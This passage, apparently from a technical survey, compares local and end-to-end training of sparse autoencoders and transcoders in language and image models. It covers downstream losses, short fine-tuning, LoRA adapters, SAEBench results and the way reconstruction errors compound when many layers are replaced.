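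An experiment by Lee and Heimersheim fits this explanation better than it fits the toy case. They took three of the SAEs that Braun and colleagues had trained at layer 6, each with an L0 near 30, and added single feature directions to GPT-2's activations. For a perturbation of a given length, pure end-to-end features changed the output least. If these features typically worked by activating unusually powerful hidden pathways, the output should have been especially sensitive to them. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that they are spread more evenly over all directions, as they would be if many had large random components that the later layers ignore. The measured sensitivity is an average, so a few features could still use a hidden pathway.

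### The downstream reconstruction loss

To make a change of route less likely, Braun and colleagues add a penalty on differences in the later activations. For an SAE at layer l of a model with L layers, the full loss is

```
KL(q, p) + (λ/n) · ‖f‖₁ + β/(L − l) · sum over k = l+1, …, L−1 of ‖â(k) − a(k)‖²
```

where a(k) is the original activation at layer k and â(k) is the spliced model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the new term. In the toy case, the unfaithful reconstruction would no longer have zero loss, because the squared error of 5 at the hidden layer would count against it.

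The sum starts at the layer after the splice, so the SAE can drop information that the later layers don't need. If the sum included the splice layer, the SAE would again have to reconstruct everything there.

At layer 6, the variant kept most of the sparsity gain from end-to-end training. Its error at that layer was larger than the local SAE's, as expected, but the two errors were almost equal in later layers. Its features were much more like the local SAE's than the pure end-to-end features were. However, the distribution of similarities had two peaks, one for features with a close local counterpart and another for features with none. The unmatched features could be important ones that local training misses, or they could reflect the freedom that remains in end-to-end training.

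The extra term reduces predictive accuracy only slightly at layers 2 and 6. But at layer 10, the variant with this term did worse than pure end-to-end training on both measures, with an L0 of 70.2 against 62.3 and a loss increase of 0.144 against 0.131.

Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the downstream loss may also bring back functionally unimportant features. Leaving the splice layer out of the loss only partly prevents this, because if an SAE drops a direction that no later block reads, the error stays in the residual stream and the loss penalizes it at every later layer.

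The very large activations at the first position of each text are a likely example. At layer 6, the pure end-to-end SAE reduced them to 11% of their original length, while the variant kept 99%. Since the two SAEs had similar effects on the average loss, GPT-2's predictions probably don't depend on the full length. Squared error still gives these activations great weight.

Braun and colleagues chose the balance between the terms partly by guesswork. They set β to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 and to 0.05 at layer 10, and say that other settings would probably work better. The low value at layer 10 may help explain why the variant there could drop the unimportant direction that the local SAE kept. They also suggest giving each later layer its own weight, or including the splice layer after all.

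### How far the argument goes

The case against relying on the output loss alone has three steps:

1. Two models can have equal outputs and compute them by different routes.
2. A mechanistic explanation is about the route.
3. A low output loss is therefore not enough to support such an explanation.

The toy case proves that the same output can come from different routes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the candidate explanations for very small networks trained on Boolean functions and found that several circuits within one network could reproduce its behavior, so behavior alone did not single out one explanation. Findings in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggest that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

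An SAE can reach the same output by a different route, but how often this happens is a separate question. The output loss for GPT-2 covers about 50,000 token probabilities at every position, far more than the single difference between two names in the DAS experiment. This should rule out many accidental matches, but not a systematic substitution like the one in the toy case, which works on all the data.

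Whether an explanation has to describe the route depends on what the explanation claims. The route matters a great deal for the claim that a certain attention head reads a certain feature, but it doesn't matter if a researcher claims only that about 30 features per token are enough to keep GPT-2's loss close to the original. Braun and colleagues' concern about pathways suggests that they take explaining a network's behavior to mean more than predicting its outputs.

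The conclusion holds for claims about mechanism, but it concerns the strength of the evidence and doesn't show that end-to-end features are wrong. Local SAEs' reconstruction errors can also push later layers into unusual states, although local training doesn't reward errors that happen to restore the right output.

Matching the later activations is better evidence that the model reached its output by the same route. An exact match at every position would be nearly conclusive, because only the layer right after the spliced-in reconstruction could then have worked differently.

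An approximate match is weaker, because a small squared error can hide a change in a direction the model is very sensitive to. The residual stream also contains only the sum of what the blocks write. If two neurons write the same vector, and a small error in their input turns one off and the other on, the stream may barely change even though a different neuron is now active. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes parallel pathways that write the same answer to the stream during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different part of the context. Similarly, a transcoder can match an MLP's output while computing it by a different route.

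Grant and colleagues tested a similar remedy by adding a loss to DAS that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this loss made the activations more natural without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, training on a version of this loss also improved results on classes left out of training. The researchers warn that smaller deviations reduce the risk of hidden pathways but do not eliminate it.

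## Short end-to-end fine-tuning and how much error it corrects

A locally trained SAE may preserve the model's predictions worse than an end-to-end one because its features leave out information the model needs, in which case only different features will help. It may also have adequate features but combine them slightly wrongly, for instance by writing an influential one too weakly, and then a small adjustment should be enough. Karvonen tested how much error a small adjustment corrects by training SAEs locally and switching to an end-to-end loss for only the last 25 million tokens. Typical training runs use 250 million to 5 billion tokens, so this is 0.5% to 10% of the total.

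### The recipe

The first phase is ordinary local training on shuffled activations. In the second phase, each step runs the original and spliced models on whole texts and minimises

```
½ · ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL(q, p) )      with   α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL(q, p)
```

The training code recalculates α for every batch. The learning rate starts at 0.00005 and falls linearly to zero.

The weight α compensates for the very different sizes of the two losses. Karvonen saw ratios between 50 and 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, the penalty weight was tuned against the squared error, so a sudden change in the size of the main loss would upset that balance. With α, the total stays equal to the squared error, so the old penalty weight should still work. In practice L0 drifted a little, and Karvonen added a rule that raises or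 lowers the penalty by 0.1% at each step to keep L0 stable.

The gradient calculation has to treat α as a constant. Otherwise α · KL would be the squared error again, and the KL divergence would have no influence on training. With α constant, a 1% reduction in the divergence lowers the loss by as much as a 1% reduction in the squared error. Suppose the squared error is 200 and the divergence is 0.4, so that α is 500. Lowering the squared error to 198 reduces the loss by 1, and so does lowering the divergence to 0.396.

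Unlike either of Braun and colleagues' end-to-end losses, this loss keeps the squared error at the SAE's own layer. In the toy case where the reconstruction gave the same output by a different route, the loss would include a squared error of 5. This term therefore discourages such substitutions, but it also makes the SAE use capacity on directions that don't affect the later layers.

Including squared error in the fine-tuning loss seems to do little harm. When Karvonen fine-tuned on the KL divergence alone, the model's loss on held-out text was practically the same as with both terms, but the squared error was significantly worse.

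### Results on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B

Karvonen compared the recipe with training SAEs on the combined loss from the start, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order. On Pythia-160M, with 80 active features per token, the fine-tuned SAE ended with a slightly lower cross-entropy than the other and took about half the time to train. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, fine-tuning matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active features. The increase in cross-entropy was generally 20% to 50% smaller with fine-tuning than with training on squared error alone. These comparisons used a constant learning rate, so learning-rate decay can't explain the result.

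With 20 active features, the fine-tuned SAE did worse than the end-to-end one. The choice of features should matter most here, because an SAE with so few active features has to leave out more. But the fine-tuning had not converged after 25 million tokens, and Karvonen suggests that more text or a better learning rate might be enough to close the gap. The result is therefore consistent with both explanations of the local SAE's shortfall.

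The end-to-end training that fine-tuning matched was also Karvonen's own version, which includes the squared error throughout. In GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues' pure end-to-end SAE at layer 6 increased the loss 57% less than a local SAE with about the same L0. That is a larger reduction than the 20% to 50% from fine-tuning, but the models and the types of SAE differ too much for a direct comparison.

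The saving in compute depends on how many SAEs a researcher trains. In the earlier case of six SAEs, end-to-end training took up to 48 times as much compute as local training. Using the end-to-end loss for 25 million of 500 million tokens lowers that maximum to 0.95 + 0.05 × 48, or about 3.4 times. If the same 25 million tokens are part of a 5-billion-token budget, it falls to about 1.2 times. The saving was smaller on Pythia-160M, where training time halved, because Karvonen trained one SAE and ran the whole model even during the local phase.

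### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, took the opposite approach and left the SAE alone. They trained small changes to the language model so that its later layers coped better with the reconstruction. Their method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

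```
W x   becomes   W x + A B x
```

If W is 2,000 by 2,000, it holds 4 million numbers. At rank 16, A is 2,000 by 16 and B is 16 by 2,000, so there are only 64,000 numbers to train. Chen and colleagues put such adapters in the attention and MLP blocks and trained them to minimise the KL divergence between the spliced, adapted model's output and the original model's.

Adapters could be used in every layer with a TopK SAE, but with a JumpReLU SAE they were used only in the layers after it. Adapters in earlier layers could have lowered the divergence just by pushing more features over their thresholds.

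On the JumpReLU SAEs of *Gemma Scope*, 15 million tokens of this training reduced the increase in cross-entropy by 30% to 55%, leaving an increase of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The improvement was largest for SAEs with few active features or small dictionaries, and for larger language models. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the increase was larger in these cases to begin with. Higher-rank adapters did better, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped.

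They also timed the method against end-to-end SAEs with 64 active features, counting the time to train the SAE itself:

| Model | Spliced cross-entropy reached | SAE plus adapters | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 h | 37 h |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 h | 243 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 h | 96 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 h | 156 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | not reached | 213 h |

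The adapters were much faster, but on Llama-3.2-1B the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. It may still have been improving after more than a week, and Chen and colleagues did not tune its learning rate. So although the table is good evidence about speed, it is poor evidence about which method is better with unlimited time.

The adapters made the loss worse on 37% of tokens, and most of the average improvement came from many small gains. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3%. Splicing in the SAE lowered this to 44.2%, and the adapters raised it to 45.8%. They recovered a similar share of the lost accuracy, about 30%, on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion.

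One objection to the adapters is that the researcher is now studying a different model. Chen and colleagues accept that this rules the method out for some purposes. They reply that splicing in an SAE already changes the model's behavior, and that the adapters bring its output closer to the original. Although this is true of the output, the adapters also change the functions that the later layers compute, so a circuit that runs through those layers may not exist in the original model. Splicing in an SAE without adapters changes the model at only one point and leaves the function of every later layer intact.

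Chen and colleagues checked whether the model was reaching its output by a different route, a possibility that had worried Braun and colleagues. Activations after the splice were slightly closer to the original model's with the adapters than without them, in both distance and direction. This is reassuring, but it would be more so if the layers were frozen, because an adapted layer can turn a wrong input into the right output where the original layer would not.

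Karvonen compared fine-tuning the SAE with adapting the model, using one TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B and 25 million tokens for each method. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE, so there is little reason to change the model when using a single SAE. Chen and colleagues also adapted a model to several SAEs inserted at once, which do far more damage than one. With three SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters lowered the cross-entropy from 3.55 to 2.45.

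### The hypothesis of a simple, correctable error

Karvonen concludes that local training finds good features but leaves an error from a common source that is easy to correct. Part of the evidence is how little a correction needs to change:

| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| Low-rank linear map applied to the SAE's reconstruction | about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE |
| Small MLP applied to the reconstruction | about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE |
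| Rank-2 LoRA on the SAE's own weights | over half of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE |
| LoRA on only the first layer after the SAE | 88% of the gain from adapting all later layers |

The last row comes from Chen and colleagues and the others from Karvonen. For an SAE with 65,536 features trained on Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional vectors, each weight matrix has about 151 million entries, but a rank-2 update to it has only about 136,000 trainable numbers. In the decoder, such an update can change every feature's direction, but only by adding combinations of the same two vectors.

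Combining methods brings little extra gain, which also suggests that they largely correct the same error. When Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE and then trained a linear map or a small MLP on top, the second step brought almost no further improvement. Combining fine-tuning with adapters in the language model also added little.

The linear map is the most informative case because it can be merged into the decoder. Replacing the reconstruction x̂ with x̂ + UVx̂ is equivalent to multiplying the decoder's directions and constant vector by (I + UV). About 60% of the gain from fine-tuning is therefore available without changing the encoder or any feature's activation on any token, which so far supports the hypothesis.

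Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report a similar effect with a different kind of SAE, which selects for each token the layer whose activation most influences the prediction. They froze its encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder on squared error plus KL divergence. The divergence fell from 495 to 98 on their scale, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK SAE. This SAE's divergence was unusually large before fine-tuning, so there was more to correct. Its cross-entropy also rose from 0.20 nats below the original model's to 0.07 above it, because the KL term pulled its predictions back toward the original model's, including its mistakes.

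This argument is incomplete because the percentages are shares of the gain from fine-tuning, and that gain is only part of the loss increase. Suppose splicing in an SAE raises the loss by 0.10 nats and fine-tuning removes 40% of that. A rank-2 correction that captures 55% of the gain removes 0.022 nats and leaves 0.078. In Karvonen's experiments, 50% to 80% of the increase remained even after full fine-tuning. There is no evidence that this remainder is easy to correct, and it may well come from the features.

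If combining these methods helps little more than using one alone, that is weak evidence that they correct a single source of error. They all minimise the KL divergence. If some information is missing from the reconstruction, no later correction can restore it, so each method can at best remove the rest of the damage. The method applied first will leave little for the next to remove, even if the damage it removed came from several unrelated errors.

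It is also unclear what the correctable error is. Shrinkage is an obvious candidate for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but the experiments with linear maps used a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty. Nor can the error consist simply of local training giving too little weight to sensitive directions. For fixed feature activations f, the decoder with the lowest squared error satisfies

```
average of (x − x̂) fᵀ = 0
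```

If we replace the squared error with eᵀFe, the measure of damage from the second-order expansion, and the sensitivity matrix F is the same for every token, the same decoder is still optimal, because the condition only multiplies the same average by F. In the earlier example with directions A and B, where sensitivity was constant, changing the decoder alone would gain nothing, because the SAE had no feature for B. Changing the decoder can help only if sensitivity varies between tokens, the errors are too large for the expansion to be accurate, or local training did not reach the best decoder. All three are plausible, and the experiments don't distinguish them.

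After fine-tuning, features learned from local reconstruction can support predictions about as good as end-to-end features do, at least with 40 or more active per token. The two methods may still find different features even when cross-entropy is equal, as the lower *SAEBench* scores of Karvonen's fully end-to-end SAEs suggest. Fine-tuning also doesn't show which set is closer to the features the model uses.

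### Effects on the features

Karvonen and others built *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations, because researchers were judging new SAEs almost entirely by sparsity and reconstruction. They ran it on more than 200 SAEs of seven types and found that better reconstruction did not reliably improve results on the other evaluations. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones also work alone, did slightly worse on sparsity and reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. A lower cross-entropy after fine-tuning therefore does not guarantee better features.

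Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from this suite for 15 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B. The results depended on the type of SAE:

| Test | What it measures | ReLU SAEs | TopK SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature, or a few, is enough to detect a concept | better | no consistent change |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact but not related ones | better | worse |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should predict profession | worse | better |
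| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a concept's features harms only that concept's classifier | worse | better |

The TopK SAEs also did worse on unlearning, which tests whether suppressing features can remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology without removing other knowledge. The changes were generally larger in ReLU SAEs, which Karvonen suggests had more room to improve because they reconstruct activations less accurately and suffer from shrinkage. That could explain why two of their scores rose, but not why the other two fell.

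Some of the pattern may come from the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's measures and concluded that researchers should not use SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that had recovered the true features less well scored higher on SCR when many features were removed. Apart from these two tests, fine-tuning improved sparse probing and RAVEL scores for ReLU SAEs and lowered RAVEL and unlearning scores for TopK SAEs.

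Chanin also reran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed, to estimate how large a difference between two single runs must be to mean anything. That SAE came from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Chen and colleagues used, so the thresholds give a rough check on their results. The numbers in the first column are how many features each test used or removed:

| Test | Before adapting the model | After | Change | Smallest reliable change |
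|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 | 0.732 | 0.760 | +0.028 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.253 | 0.260 | +0.007 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.325 | 0.342 | +0.017 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 | 0.128 | 0.184 | +0.056 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.372 | 0.412 | +0.040 | 0.039 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | −0.002 | 0.016 |

Chen and colleagues describe the improvements in sparse probing, SCR and TPP as meaningful. Only one change in the table passes its threshold, and only just, on a test where Chanin found that scores fall during training. The largest gain Chen and colleagues report, from 0.400 to 0.526 for SCR with 100 features removed, is probably too big to be noise of this kind, but the score did not improve with 50 features removed. These comparisons are approximate because the noise may differ between SAEs, but they suggest that adapting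 the model made the features neither much more nor much less useful.

RAVEL's main score has a much lower threshold, 0.004, so Karvonen's RAVEL results are less likely to be noise. Full end-to-end training also had low scores on RAVEL, SCR, TPP and feature absorption. Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role, such as when a "mammal" feature does not activate on pigs. Without SCR and TPP, the evidence against end-to-end features comes from RAVEL and absorption. Chanin did not audit absorption and could not check RAVEL against known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model.

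Karvonen suspected that unshuffled text lowered the end-to-end scores, but a separate test on TopK SAEs did not support this. Fine-tuning with 32 texts per batch, which mixes contexts far more than two texts do, made no significant difference to the scores. The test covered only the short fine-tuning phase, and the effect could be larger over a full training run.

### Use in released dictionaries

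Fine-tuning on the output has reached at least one large public collection. For the few *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries that they fine-tuned end to end, McDougall and colleagues used a generalized form of Karvonen's loss:

```
( squared error + α · β · KL ) / (1 + β)
```

Here α is again the ratio of the two losses, and β weights the KL divergence relative to the squared error. Setting β = 1 gives Karvonen's loss, and β = 0 gives ordinary local training. The method applies to transcoders as well as SAEs.

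End-to-end fine-tuning is not the default for the Gemma Scope 2 collection. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the sparsity penalties and nested Matryoshka training that all the dictionaries share, but doesn't mention end-to-end fine-tuning. The repository for one of the chat models, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, sorts its dictionaries by type and position in the model and has no separate folder for fine-tuned versions. Anyone who downloads one of these dictionaries should therefore assume it was trained with a local objective unless its documentation states otherwise.

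## How errors build up when many layers are replaced

Splicing in one reconstruction leaves the model's other layers unchanged. To trace a computation from the first layer to the last, researchers instead build a replacement model, in which transcoders usually replace all the MLP blocks. The attention blocks and normalisation stay in place. Each transcoder then receives a residual stream that contains the errors of earlier transcoders. Even a few replacements can degrade the model much more than one, as Chen and colleagues found when they inserted three SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B.

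### Three ways to run a replacement

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three protocols. In the single-layer protocol, a transcoder replaces one MLP and the rest of the model is unchanged. In the clean-input protocol, transcoders replace every MLP, but each encoder reads the activations that the original model computes on the same text. In the error-propagating protocol, each encoder reads the replacement model's own activations, which include errors from earlier transcoders.

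A small example shows the difference. Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1, and each of two MLPs outputs a copy of its input. The stream then doubles twice, from 1 to 2 to 4. Each transcoder gives an output that is 10% too large:

| Protocol | Stream after layer 1 | Input to the second MLP or transcoder | Final value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
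| Single-layer, first MLP | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| Single-layer, second MLP | 2 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| Clean-input | 2.1 | 2 | 4.3 | 0.30 |
| Error-propagating | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.41 | 0.41 |

With clean inputs, the first transcoder's error of 0.1 stays in the stream but doesn't affect the second transcoder's output. When errors propagate, the second transcoder copies the first one's error and adds its own. A transcoder that reproduced its MLP exactly would give the same result under all three protocols.

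Local training corresponds to the clean-input protocol, because the encoders receive only activations from the original model. A replacement model that runs on its own has to use the error-propagating protocol, so its transcoders receive inputs they were never trained on.

### From one layer's error to the next

Let F be the function that an original layer computes, including its attention block and the residual connection, and let F̂ be the same layer with a transcoder in place of the MLP. If h is the original stream and h̃ the replacement's, the error at layer ℓ is e(ℓ) = h̃(ℓ) − h(ℓ). Adding and subtracting F(h̃) splits the next error into two parts:

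```
e(ℓ+1) = F̂(h̃) − F(h)
       = [ F(h̃) − F(h) ]  +  [ F̂(h̃) − F(h̃) ]
       ≈      J e(ℓ)       +        ε(h̃)
```

The first part is the change that the incoming error would cause in the original layer's output. For small errors, this is the layer's Jacobian J times the error. The second part is the fresh error, the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output on the layer's input in the replacement model. In the example, J is 2, so the first error of 0.1 becomes 0.2. The fresh error is 10% of 2.1, or 0.21, and the sum is 0.41.

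On the original input, the fresh error would have been only 0.20. To first order, the drift changes it as follows:

```
ε(h̃) ≈ ε(h) + (Ĵ − J) e(ℓ)
```

Here Ĵ is the Jacobian of the layer with the transcoder. Local training makes ε(h) small but doesn't directly compare the two Jacobians, so a transcoder can match its MLP closely on the training text and still give the wrong change in output when its input shifts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) offers some evidence that this happens. It found that the Jacobians of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B matched those of the MLPs mainly through features that closely copied single neurons. The first-order formula also fails for larger drifts, where the fresh error can grow faster than the formula predicts.

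Applying the recursion repeatedly shows that the final error is the sum of all the fresh errors, each multiplied by the Jacobians of the layers after it. Its size depends on the directions of the errors as well as their lengths. Suppose that each of 17 layers adds a fresh error of length 0.1, and that every layer multiplies the length of the error it receives by the same factor:

| Factor per layer | Independent directions | Same direction |
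|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 1.70 |
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 4.05 |

If each of 17 replaced layers adds an independent error of length 0.1, the errors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. Their squared lengths therefore add, and the total length is about 0.1 × √17, or 0.41. Errors that point in the same direction add in full. If each layer also amplifies the earlier errors by 10%, the total length is 0.1 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1¹⁶), or 4.05, which is nearly 10 times as large.

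Transcoders in neighboring layers may make similar errors. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same feature and no dictionary has an entry for it, every reconstruction leaves out the same direction. Shrinkage also makes successive outputs consistently too small. But transcoders trained separately may make different errors on details.

Several things could damp the growth. In many models, including the 18-layer one discussed below, the residual stream gets longer with depth. Normalisation divides by this length, so an early error has less influence on later blocks unless it grows too. If the stream started at length 1 and grew by 10% per layer, its length would be 5.05 after 17 layers, and an error of 0.41 would be only 8% of that. Later blocks may also be insensitive to an error's direction, or may partly correct the error. Thresholds help in some cases, because a small drift doesn't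 activate a feature far below its threshold.

But the growth of the stream doesn't protect against every error. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a model has to keep amplifying information that later layers need, since new information would otherwise drown it out. The layers that do this would also amplify any error that lies in the same direction as that information.

For cross-layer transcoders, the fresh error at a layer also depends on inputs at earlier layers, because features that read there contribute to the output. This could help, because a feature that reads at layer 1 has an almost undisturbed input, and its contribution to layer 15 doesn't pass through 14 other dictionaries. But a wrong activation at layer 1 also directly affects the reconstruction at every later layer.

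### The replacement model in Circuit Tracing

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first layer of the research model has no MLP, so its transcoder covers 17 layers. They used a local objective, the squared error summed over all layers. The sparsity penalty weighted each feature's activation by the length of the feature's decoder vectors, then applied tanh. Because tanh levels off for large values, this penalty is closer to a count of active features than an L1 penalty is.

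| Model | Features in the largest transcoder | L0 | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

If these percentages are shares of squared length, as they usually are, a typical error is about 34% as long as the MLP output in the smaller model and 47% as long in Haiku. The errors are smaller relative to the residual stream, which contains the outputs of many blocks.

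Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for the 18-layer model without any corrections and checked how often its top-ranked token matched the original's. With the largest transcoder, they matched in 50% of cases. The test used short sequences from the Pile, a large text collection, and included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Agreement on unfiltered text is probably higher than 50%, although Barez and colleagues summarise the result as agreement on about half of prompts from the Pile, which sounds like a figure for ordinary text. The filter leaves out confident predictions, which are common in ordinary text, and a damaged model would probably still get many of them right. A small change is also more likely to alter the ranking in the cases that remain. However, the filter also removes tokens that the original model gets wrong, where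 agreement could be lower.

Even with this allowance, the replacement is far from a full substitute. Ameisen and colleagues call top-1 agreement a hard test because one error anywhere in the computation can severely degrade the result.

With the same total number of features, cross-layer transcoders matched the original model more often than transcoders trained separately at each layer. They also did better on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. Both kinds did much better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. Agreement with the original model improved as the dictionaries grew.

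A cross-layer transcoder takes more compute to train than a per-layer transcoder with the same number of features, because it has many more decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, while one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,840 hours. They report that with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on some measures and about as well on others, because they needed fewer features to reach the same performance.

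The average reconstruction error also hides large differences between layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With 10 active features per token in every layer, the transcoders left roughly 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and less than 4% in the last layer. The calculation above is therefore unrealistic in assuming that every layer adds an equal fresh error. The middle layers add the largest errors relative to their outputs, and those errors can grow through the many layers that follow.

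Zhuo and colleagues' method fixes the total number of active features at 360 per token and lets training decide how to divide them between layers. Training gave most of layers 10 to 22 between 12 and 14 features each, and the last layer fewer than one on average. Compared with an equal division, reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. Average unexplained variance fell only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%, but the benefit could be larger than this suggests, because errors in the last layers pass through few later layers.

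### Full replacement in image models

Image classifiers allow a more direct test of how damage grows with the number of layers replaced. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos et al., 2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class name whose representation is most similar to the image's. Its vision part has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. This part cuts the image into patches, gives each patch a token, and uses one extra summary token for the comparison with the class names.

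They trained transcoders on the original model's activations and then replaced a growing range of MLPs, with errors passing from layer to layer. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by the version of CLIP with larger patches, when transcoders handled all tokens with 128 active features per layer:

| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100, cross-layer | CIFAR-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, cross-layer | ImageNet-100, per-layer |
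|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| 10–11 | 61.20 | 61.48 | 80.58 | 80.74 |
| 7–11 | 62.08 | 61.10 | 80.44 | 80.02 |
| 3–11 | 54.84 | 56.16 | 75.36 | 76.54 |
| 0–11 | 51.12 | 53.89 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

Replacing the last five layers did almost no harm, even though reconstruction on CIFAR-100 was worst around layers 7 to 9, where the cross-layer transcoder left about 14% of the variance unexplained. When layers 0 to 2 were replaced as well, performance fell by another 3.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 on ImageNet-100, although layer 0 had one of the best reconstructions, with less than 4% unexplained. The recursion predicts this pattern if early errors grow as they pass through the model and also push later transcoders off their training distribution.

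Part of the pattern arises simply because the classification uses only the summary token and no attention block follows the last MLP, in layer 11. Errors at the patches in that layer therefore cannot affect the answer, and errors in the layers just before it have few chances to do so. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs only at the summary token, accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original even with all 12 layers replaced. The patches kept their original MLPs, so attention still carried mostly correct information from them to the summary token.

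The damage also rose faster than the reconstruction error. In the version of CLIP with smaller patches, the original accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 84.34%. Three ways of enforcing sparsity gave these results with every MLP replaced at all tokens:

| Sparsity method | Variance unexplained, average over layers | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 5.0% | 83.12% | 1.2 |
| TopK | 5.5% | 80.94% | 3.4 |
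| TopK by absolute value | 9.2% | 70.78% | 13.6 |

An error less than twice as large led to a loss of accuracy 11 times as large. One explanation is that errors compound across layers. Another is that classification tolerates errors until they are large enough to change the closest class, after which accuracy falls quickly. Accuracy can also miss disagreements with the original model, since a replacement can gain some correct answers while losing others. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose to 62.08%, so some answers must have changed even though the total number correct hardly did.

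With all layers and tokens replaced, per-layer transcoders did slightly better than cross-layer transcoders on both datasets in the first table and on a third, COCO. This conflicts with the language-model result, but the vision model has fewer layers, and both kinds of transcoder had 128 active features in every layer, far more than the 88 per token in Anthropic's largest transcoder for the 18-layer model. With so many active features, sharing them across layers may help less.

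Errors can build up even more in an image generator, because it runs the same network several times and feeds each result into the next run. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) replaced MLPs with transcoders in FLUX.1 schnell, which turns random noise into an image in four steps. Its first 19 blocks each have one MLP for the text and another for the image. The researchers replaced all 32 MLPs in the first 16 of these blocks and left the remaining 41 blocks unchanged. At the end of training, the transcoders left 4% to 30% of the variance unexplained for the image and about 1% or less for the text.

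They then generated images from 512 prompts without correcting any errors. Before the final conversion to pixels, the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original model's and a mean squared error of 0.479. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by about 66% of their length. The images still kept the general composition, object positions and style, and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

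Mazur and colleagues conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. The pictures support this for broad features, but the similarity score is hard to judge without a comparison, such as the score for a model with those MLPs removed. The test also didn't include a clean-input run, so it doesn't show how much of the final difference comes from drift.

### Why reconstruction error does not settle the question

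Replacing every MLP in a language model can greatly increase its loss. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) did this in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, using a 410-million-parameter Pythia model adapted to biology. The model reads a cell as a list of gene names and predicts the cell's type.

| Version | Validation loss | KL divergence from the original |
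|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.48 | 0 |
| All MLPs replaced by transcoders | 4.63 | 2.41 |
| All MLPs removed | 12.67 | 10.52 |

The transcoders recover 79% of the loss relative to removing the MLPs. But the loss still rises by 2.15 nats, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by a factor of more than eight. Hosokawa and colleagues used small dictionaries of 8,192 features and trained them on only 60 million tokens, so better transcoders would probably increase the loss less.

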